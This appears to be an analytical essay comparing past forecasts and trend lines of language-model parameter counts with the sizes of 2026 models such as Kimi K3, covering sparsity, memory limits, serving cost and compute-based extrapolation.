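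The table omits two models that were announced. In July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese company MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, over six times as many as the 428 billion in its flagship, M3. K3 overtook the planned model within days. Meta had announced the other, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, in April 2025. Moonshot AI's claim to the record would be false if Meta had published Behemoth's weights before K3 appeared, because K2 was only about half Behemoth's size.

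### Growth in total and active parameters

Total parameters grew faster than active parameters among the record-holders, but the gap disappears once the line includes Mistral Large 4 and Ergo.

| Models included | Slope, total (OOMs per year) | Doubling time, total | Slope, active (OOMs per year) | Doubling time, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 13 months | 0.10 | 37 months |
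| The same and Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 10 months | 0.25 | 14 months |
| The same, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo | 0.14 | 26 months | 0.14 | 25 months |

From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters rose 2.4-fold but active parameters rose only 1.3-fold. K3 has 1.75 times as many total parameters as V4-Pro and more than twice as many active ones. The active share, which had been falling, rose from 3.1% in V4-Pro to 3.7% in K3. It is about 5% in Mistral Large 4 and Ergo.

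These slopes are all imprecise. With all six models, the 95% intervals are −0.19 to 0.47 for total parameters and −0.10 to 0.39 for active ones, so the data don't rule out zero growth in either. A line through the record-holders' totals must rise, because each record-holder is by definition larger than the last.

Comparing each company's models with its earlier ones partly avoids this problem. DeepSeek mainly increased total parameters. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot AI increased active parameters by a factor of 3.2 and total parameters by a factor of 2.7. The largest open models were therefore not becoming steadily sparser.

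### Arithmetic and memory

Developers favour sparse models because extra experts add parameters without adding much computation. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of South Korea's A.X K2 increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameter count at 33 billion. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, so adding 64 experts to each of roughly 60 layers adds about 169 billion parameters, a quarter of the model's 688 billion.

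The saving in training is large. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. V4-Pro has four times as many parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens, but with about a quarter of the compute.

The share of experts in use gives only a rough idea of the active parameter count. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and that share of its 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave this figure as an estimate before the technical report came out. The true count is 104 billion, because every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared components.

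Computation per token depends on the length of the text as well as the number of active parameters, because attention compares each token with earlier ones. V4-Pro has more active parameters than DeepSeek's earlier V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it uses only 27% as much computation per token because DeepSeek redesigned the attention layers.

A model with more total parameters needs more memory, and how much more depends on numerical precision. Amazon offers Ergo in three formats, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists their file sizes. Dividing each size by Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters gives the storage per parameter, which we can use to estimate K3's size. The last column compares that estimate with the 14 TB of fast memory in one GB200 rack, a unit of 72 Nvidia chips.

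| Format | Ergo file | Bytes per parameter | K3 at the same rate | Share of one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.22 TB | 2.02 | 5.7 TB | 40% |
| 8-bit | 1.17 TB | 1.06 | 3.0 TB | 21% |
| 4-bit | 0.63 TB | 0.57 | 1.6 TB | 11% |

Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the model fits easily on a single rack and leaves more than 12 TB free. Much of that space goes to the cache, which stores intermediate results for each user's text and can be large when many users have long documents open.

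Older servers had much less memory. *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) gives 0.64 to 1.44 TB for a typical server with eight Nvidia chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 0.57 TB in 4-bit form and fits on such a server, but K3 does not. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 needs only four of Nvidia's newer chips.

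Serving many users together also weakens the advantage of sparsity. Different tokens need different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the share of K3's experts that a batch of k tokens uses is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^k

A single token uses 1.8% of the experts, 64 tokens together use 68%, and 256 use 99%. A busy server therefore reads almost the whole model at each step, but does only a small part of the arithmetic of a dense model that size.

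These costs give developers a reason to seek the same quality with fewer parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 8 or 16 billion active. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has nearly three times as many parameters, though it scored lower on a test of long documents (45.2% against 51.5%). DeepSeek also reports comparable world knowledge, which is some evidence against Li's finding that models of a given size don't store more facts over time.

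### Five years after Switch-C

The recent growth is much smaller when measured from the record of early 2021. K3 has 1.8 times as many parameters as Switch-C, which appeared five and a half years earlier. That is growth of 11% a year, or a doubling every 6.6 years. Alibaba's M6-10T reportedly had more than three times as many parameters as K3.

Computation per token grew far more, since K3's active parameter count is about 70 times Switch-C's. K3 still uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3.

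In May 2026 the research firm Omdia estimated that the largest "frontier" models had grown by around 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The estimate comes from its report *AI Model Trends Spring 2026*. BizTechReports reprinted the announcement as *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026). The announcement doesn't define "frontier" or name the models at the start and end of the period, and the estimate depends heavily on both choices.

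| Starting model | Final model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-C (Jan 2021) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | 0.4% |
| Switch-C (Jan 2021) | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 11% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Oct 2021) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | 28% |

Omdia's 5% figure plausibly summarizes the period if the starting point is a sparse model such as Switch-C. It is misleading for any particular year because it averages a rise, a fall and another rise. K3, which appeared two months after the announcement, would have raised the estimate.

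Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, attributed much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. He argued that models increasingly get their performance from tools running on cheap ordinary processors instead of from more work on expensive GPUs. This may explain some recent choices, but the largest dense models stopped growing in 2022, before agents were widely used. The Chinchilla result and the cost of serving users fit that timing better.

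### A forecast of 1,400 trillion parameters

Vladimir Nesov expects much faster growth. His post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (2026), predicts that the largest models will have about 10 trillion parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. For each year, he calculates how large a model the hardware could serve and how large a model the available compute could train, then uses the smaller figure as his prediction rather than extending a trend line.

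The first calculation starts from speed. Nesov wants each user to receive up to 80 tokens per second and assumes that the model produces three tokens in each pass, so a pass can take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. He divides the model over N racks that work one after another. Half the memory holds weights and the other half holds the cache. If a chip needs T milliseconds to read its whole memory, a pass takes at least

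(N + 1) × T / 2

because each rack spends T/2 reading its weights, and reading the cache adds T/2 in total. A GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory, which allows two racks. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, takes 13 and allows four.

With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two parameters, so half of a rack's memory can hold as many parameters as the whole rack has bytes. If weights fill half the memory, the limit is about 14 trillion parameters for one GB200 rack, about 27 trillion for two, and 83 trillion for four Rubin racks with about 20 TB each.

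The same calculation for 2024 suggests another reason why leading models were small that year. By Nesov's estimate, the compute available then justified a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, but servers could run a model of at most 1.3 trillion at his target speed. Developers could exceed this limit by accepting slower output. GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, did so in 2023, when speed mattered less because models did not yet generate long reasoning.

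For training, Nesov estimates how much electrical power a leading company can devote to one model, from 0.3 gigawatts for a 2026 model to 11 for a 2031 model. He assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak speed. If r is the best number of training tokens per active parameter and C is compute, the best active count is

√(C / 6r)

He sets r at 120 for models with 8 times as many total as active parameters, and at 240 when the ratio is 30. For 2028, with 2 × 10²⁸ operations and a ratio of 30, the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion training tokens.

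Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, and the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as many. He splits the shortfall evenly, giving the model √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times as many active parameters as it would have with enough data and training it on the same data 2.1 times. The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters and, with 30 total parameters for each active one, about 240 trillion in total.

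| Year | Training compute | Total ÷ active | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | under 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 |
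| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

This is a slope of 0.43 orders of magnitude per year from 2026 to 2031, but most of the growth comes between 2027 and 2028. Nesov raises the ratio from 8 to 30 for 2028 because he expects much larger racks to become common that year. With the ratio still at 8, the 2028 figure would be about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion.

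Training compute also grows less than the jump in size suggests. If a model of the same design grew 24-fold and its training text grew in proportion, it would need 576 times the compute. Nesov's 2028 model has only 15 times the compute of his 2026 model.

Open models have 18 to 33 total parameters for each active one. Nesov argues that a ratio of 8 is still plausible for the largest closed models because their developers have more training compute. For a fixed total, he argues, a model with more active parameters is better, so a company with enough compute would choose one. In his view, Chinese developers are short of training compute, so they use few active parameters and fill the remaining memory with experts. A commenter who had favoured higher ratios found this largely convincing.

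The commenter also objected to the tokens-per-parameter figures. Research on Farseer, a newer scaling law, suggests that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would make future models smaller than forecast. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations and that he prefers to rely on measured ratios. But his starting point of 40 tokens per parameter for dense models comes from Meta's extrapolation for Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecast for 2031 extends it to more than 5,000 times as much compute.

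Repeating the data may be a more serious problem. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more when they are trained repeatedly on the same data. Nesov's models for 2028 to 2031 combine high sparsity with two to four passes through the data, the conditions in which this effect appears. But the experiments used models with at most about a billion active parameters, and the effect may differ in models thousands of times larger.

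Hardware delays could also disrupt the schedule. The 2028 forecast relies on Kyber, a planned Nvidia rack with about 110 TB of memory, and another commenter cited a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had postponed it. A model with 240 trillion parameters could still be served on Rubin racks, but more slowly. It would need 12 racks instead of the four that Nesov's target speed allows, and by his formula it would generate at most about 36 tokens per second for each user.

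Nesov thinks the largest models will probably at least approach the sizes he gives. Most of the cost of serving comes from active parameters and the cache, so he sees little reason for companies to leave memory unused. His starting point is still unconfirmed, because no developer has documented a language model with 10 trillion parameters in 2026. The largest open model has 2.8 trillion, and Li's revised interval for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 15 trillion, is too wide to show whether that model reaches 10 trillion.

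## How each trend line compares with the models of 2026

Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, has a documented size of 2.8 trillion parameters, so it can be compared with earlier trend lines. Extended to that month, the lines predict anywhere from 1.1 billion parameters to a 35-digit number. Only three come within about a factor of ten of K3's size.

### Every line extended to July 2026

Most rows in the table start from a real model's parameter count. The number of doublings is the months from that model to July 2026 divided by the doubling time. For example, AlexNet came 166 months before K3, so a doubling time of 39.1 months gives 166 / 39.1 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or growth by a factor of 19, from 60 million parameters to about 1.1 billion. The two landmark rows start from the fitted line's value instead.

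| Line | Doubling time | Starting point | Doublings | Size in July 2026 | Compared with K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 1952 to 2018 | 39.1 months | AlexNet, 60 million | 4.2 | 1.1 billion | 2,500 times too low |
| Epoch AI (2021), before the speed-up, slow end | 24 months | AlexNet | 6.9 | 7.2 billion | 390 times too low |
| The same, fast end | 18 months | AlexNet | 9.2 | 36 billion | 78 times too low |
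| Villalobos and colleagues, above 70 billion | no growth | GPT-3, 175 billion | 0 | 175 billion | 16 times too low |
| Villalobos and colleagues, below 20 billion | 8 months | GPT-NeoX-20B, Feb 2022 | 6.6 | 2.0 trillion | 1.4 times too low |
| Twelve landmarks | 8.7 months | 6.2 million, Sep 2012 | 19 | 3.2 trillion | 1.2 times too high |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 10.1 months | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | 4.0 | 28 trillion | 10 times too high |
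| Epoch AI (2021), language, slow end | 8 months | GPT-3 | 9.3 | 107 trillion | 38 times too high |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2018 to 2022 | 4.2 months | GPT-3 | 17.6 | 35,000 trillion | 13,000 times too high |
| The same, web version | 4.0 months | GPT-3 | 18.5 | 65,000 trillion | 23,000 times too high |
| Hugging Face, tenfold a year | 3.6 months | GPT-3 | 20.5 | 260,000 trillion | 92,000 times too high |
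| Gholami and colleagues | 2.8 months | GPT-3 | 26.8 | 20 million trillion | 7 million times too high |
| Nvidia keynote | 2.5 months | GPT-3 | 29.6 | 140 million trillion | 51 million times too high |
| Seven language landmarks | 2.4 months | 114 million, Jun 2018 | 40 | 180 million trillion | 63 million times too high |
| *Moore's Law, but on Spice* | 0.9 months | Switch-C, 1.57 trillion | 73 | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | far too high |

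Few of these analysts meant their trend lines to extend to 2026. The post with the steepest rate called it unlikely to last even a year, and Gholami and colleagues were describing growth from 2018 to 2022.

Closed models may be larger than K3, but not by enough to match the steep trend lines. Li's highest revised estimate is 5.3 trillion parameters, for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 17.1 trillion. Even the top of that interval is below the 28 trillion projected from the GPT-3-to-GPT-4 growth rate. The interval may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used for calibration support estimates above about a trillion. Li also gives no estimate for Google's Gemini 3 models, since he used one of them to set the difficulty of his questions. But the GPT-5.5 Pro estimate would have to be about 6,600 times too low for the 4.2-month line to be correct.

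The starting point matters almost as much as the slope. GPT-3 was far larger than the typical model of its time, so a line that starts from it stays too high. Villalobos and colleagues put the boundary between their earlier and later periods at 30 million parameters. Doubling every 4.2 months for eight years from that size gives about 230 trillion parameters, rather than the 35,000 trillion projected from GPT-3. The lower figure is still about 80 times the size of K3.

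The same change makes one of the close projections far too low. That projection starts from GPT-NeoX-20B, which is at the very top of the group of models below 20 billion parameters, and starting there tends to give a high result. With a start of 30 million parameters in mid-2018, a doubling time of 8 months gives only 123 billion, and K3 has 23 times as many.

Comparing these lines with K3 also makes the slow ones look somewhat worse than they are. A least-squares line runs through the middle of a sample, while K3 is the largest open model of its time, so a correct line could pass well below it. But K3 is 3.4 orders of magnitude above the 1952-to-2018 line, more than four times the typical residual of the twelve landmarks. Even the largest model would not normally be that far above the line if the old growth rate had continued.

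### The near hit of the twelve-landmark line

The closest line is the one through the twelve landmarks from AlexNet to GPT-3. July 2026 is 13.83 years after September 2012, and

6.79 + 0.413 × 13.83 ≈ 12.51

which corresponds to about 3.2 trillion parameters. K3 is just 0.06 orders of magnitude below the line, after an extrapolation of more than six years.

I don't think this success counts for much. The 95% prediction interval for a new model at that date has a half-width of

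2.23 × 0.77 × √(1 + 1/12 + 8.88² / 71.13) ≈ 2.56

orders of magnitude, where 8.88 is the number of years from the average date of the sample. The interval therefore runs from 9 billion to about 1,200 trillion parameters. It would have included GPT-2's successors of 2020 and a model ten times the size of the rumoured GPT-4. The line itself, without the scatter of individual models, is uncertain between 42 billion and 250 trillion.

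Leaving out a single landmark can break the match. The line gives 0.7 trillion parameters for July 2026 without GPT-3, and 27 trillion without AlexNet. The two-line fit described the same twelve models much better, but its later line gives 63 million times K3's parameter count.

The match also depends on using K3's total parameter count. All twelve landmarks are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same. Moonshot AI's technical report gives K3 104 billion active parameters, which is 1/31 of the line's value. A 2020 forecast of computation per token based on the line would have been far too high.

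### Which models are above and below it

The twelve-landmark line is still useful for comparison because it covers the whole period at a moderate slope. GPT-3 was 19 times above this line, and the table continues the comparison with later models.

| Model | Date | Type | Total parameters | Size on the line | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | Jan 2021 | sparse | 1.57 trillion | 17 billion | 91 times above |
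| Model-F | Apr 2021 | recommender | 12 trillion | 22 billion | 550 times above |
| M6-10T | Oct 2021 | sparse | 10 trillion | 35 billion | 280 times above |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | dense | 530 billion | 35 billion | 15 times above |
| GLaM | Dec 2021 | sparse | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 29 times above |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | dense | 280 billion | 41 billion | 6.8 times above |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | dense | 70 billion | 52 billion | 1.3 times above |
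| PaLM | Apr 2022 | dense | 540 billion | 57 billion | 9.5 times above |
| LLaMA 65B | Feb 2023 | dense | 65 billion | 126 billion | 1.9 times below |
| GPT-4 (reported size) | Mar 2023 | sparse | 1.8 trillion | 136 billion | 13 times above |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | dense | 70 billion | 187 billion | 2.7 times below |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | dense | 70 billion | 381 billion | 5.4 times below |
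| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | dense | 405 billion | 484 billion | 1.2 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | sparse | 671 billion | 719 billion | 1.1 times below |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | sparse | 1.04 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 1.2 times below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | sparse | 1.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 1.6 times below |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | sparse | 2.8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 1.2 times below |
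| Mistral Large 4 | Oct 2026 | sparse | 1 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 4.1 times below |
| MiniMax-M4 | Dec 2026 | sparse | 2.74 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.8 times below |
| Ergo | Dec 2026 | sparse | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 4.4 times below |

Every model in the table up to PaLM is above the line, and every later one except GPT-4 is below it. Parameter counts first exceeded the line, then stalled while it caught up, and then grew again at a similar slope. The line was nearly ten times too low for PaLM in April 2022 and five times too high for Llama 3 70B in April 2024.

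Most of the models very far above the line are there because they are sparse. The 137-billion-parameter model that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 was about 360 times the line's value. Google's GShard, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists at more than 600 billion parameters in 2020, was at least 37 times the line's value. Model-F and the large 2014 version of Word2Vec are far above the line because of their embedding tables.

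The dense models above the line date from before developers widely adopted Chinchilla's law. The Llama models, which Meta trained on far more text, are below the line. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, from the image era, are also below it because their designs were more efficient.

In the open models since DeepSeek-V3, heavy training and the cost of serving users keep active parameter counts low, while the extra experts bring the totals back up towards the line. MiniMax-M4 is an extreme case, using only 66 billion parameters per token, or 2.4% of its total, according to Gigazine's *総パラメーター数2兆7400億の巨大AIモデル「MiniMax-M4」が登場、中国製AIチップでNVIDIA製チップを使う競合AIの3倍の処理量を達成*. That puts its active count a factor of 73 below the line. MiniMax also cut the cache stored for each token to a quarter, because Chinese companies have limited access to fast memory.

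Mistral Large 4 and Ergo are further below the line by total size because their developers weren't trying to set a size record. Amazon designed Ergo for software agents and professional work, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that it generates over 400 tokens per second on the company's own chips. Leaving these two models out of a table would make the line look more accurate than it is.

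Closed models can't be placed with any confidence. Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 would put it 1.8 times above the line for April 2026, but his interval runs from 1.7 times below to 5.9 times above.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

In April 2021, Jensen Huang forecast models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. M6-10T, with 10 trillion, fulfilled the first forecast, but the second failed. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and K3, three years after the deadline, has about 2.8 trillion.

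The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was too high by the same factor of 56, if the reported 1.8 trillion is right. The leaked sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so the rumour was almost certainly far off.

In December 2024, Erdil gave probabilities for two forecasts, including an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Li's revised table is the best available evidence for checking these forecasts. The last column below is based on the assumption that Li's errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

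| Model | Estimate | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.94 to 9.6 trillion | 76% |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.62 to 6.3 trillion | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.61 to 6.3 trillion | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 trillion | 0.27 to 2.7 trillion | 14% |

Three of the four estimates are above GPT-4's reported size, but all four intervals include it. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 is some further evidence that Grok 4 is larger than GPT-4.

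Comparing the models' scores directly avoids relying on the leaked figure. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of Li's questions correctly, which his formula converts to about 620 billion parameters. All four newer models scored higher, but some of that lead may come from reasoning or richer training text rather than size. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 70.7% with reasoning and 14.6 points less without it, which would put it below GPT-4, but GPT-5 scored 75.8% without reasoning.

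*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) takes a different approach, estimating a lower bound on a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts, and almost every developer's training data includes them. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense models, and its lower bounds for 16 mixture-of-experts models were all below the true sizes. The method could settle the forecast in only one direction, because a lower bound above 1.8 trillion parameters would be evidence that a model is larger than GPT-4, but no lower bound can show that a model is smaller.

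Erdil's first forecast is unsettled, but I think it is more likely right than wrong. Full documentation from the developers would settle most of the question, though someone would still have to decide which models count as the next generation.

His other forecast was a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release. That period ends around mid-2028, so the forecast can't be judged yet. He based it on a calculation that existing hardware could serve a model 50 times as large as GPT-4, but at only 10 to 20 tokens per second and a cost of about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, he thought, most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

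Growth so far is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it. Li's estimates rise about 2.6-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Musk's parameter counts for xAI's models have gone down since Grok 4. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* gives his figure for Grok 4.7 as 2.1 trillion. Grok 5, at an announced 6 trillion, would be twice the size of Grok 4. In November 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

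Open models have grown faster. Kimi's total parameter count rose 2.7-fold between July 2025 and July 2026, and at that rate it would grow about 20-fold in three years. But neither K3.1 Pro nor MiniMax-M4 has since exceeded K3. Nesov's forecast of 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and Erdil's forecast cannot both be right if such a model appears before the window closes.

### Extrapolating from compute instead

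Training compute has grown much more steadily than parameter counts. Sevilla and colleagues' data for 2010 to 2022 showed 4.4-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed the same rate in September 2025. The samples overlap, which partly explains the agreement. Over the same years, the logarithmic growth rate of parameter counts increased ninefold, and then the counts began to fall.

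If developers follow Chinchilla's law, model size grows with the square root of compute, or by a factor of √4.4 ≈ 2.1 a year. From AlexNet to K3, this gives

2.1^13.83 ≈ 28,000

when calculated without rounding √4.4. The actual growth in total parameters was about 47,000-fold. Starting from AlexNet's 60 million, the rule gives 1.7 trillion parameters for July 2026, and K3 is 1.7 times as large. That is better than almost every line in the first table.

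Starting from Chinchilla also gives 1.7 trillion parameters, but starting from GPT-3, which was too large for its compute by the same law, gives 17 trillion. The exponent matters even more, since starting from AlexNet gives about 190 trillion with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 in place of one half. A forecaster in 2020 or 2021 would probably have used that exponent, so the compute trend alone would not have prevented a large error.

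The law also describes dense models, while the compute of a sparse model depends on its number of active parameters. That number grew about 1,700-fold from AlexNet to K3, and the rule overestimates this growth by a factor of 16.

Two earlier open models show why the total looked right. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion training tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. The best dense size in the table is Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate scaled by the square root of compute.

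| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Best dense size for that compute | 154 billion | 275 billion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion, 4.7 times below | 49 billion, 5.6 times below |
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion, 6.8 times above | 1.6 trillion, 5.8 times above |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 475 | 673 |

The rule gives a size roughly midway between the two counts on a logarithmic scale. K3's counts presumably differ from it in the same directions. The total came out close in July 2026 because the large open models had less compute than the trend implies, and sparsity made up the difference. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest open model ten months later, used slightly fewer than 10²⁵.

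Moonshot AI also claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The square-root rule does not account for such gains, which let a developer reach the same quality with less compute.

Forecasting total parameters from compute also requires predicting the number of training tokens per active parameter and the ratio of total to active parameters. The second ratio was 18 for DeepSeek-V3 but roughly 1,000 for Switch-C. Even among the open models released from October to December 2026, it ranged from 19 for Mistral Large 4 to 42 for MiniMax-M4.
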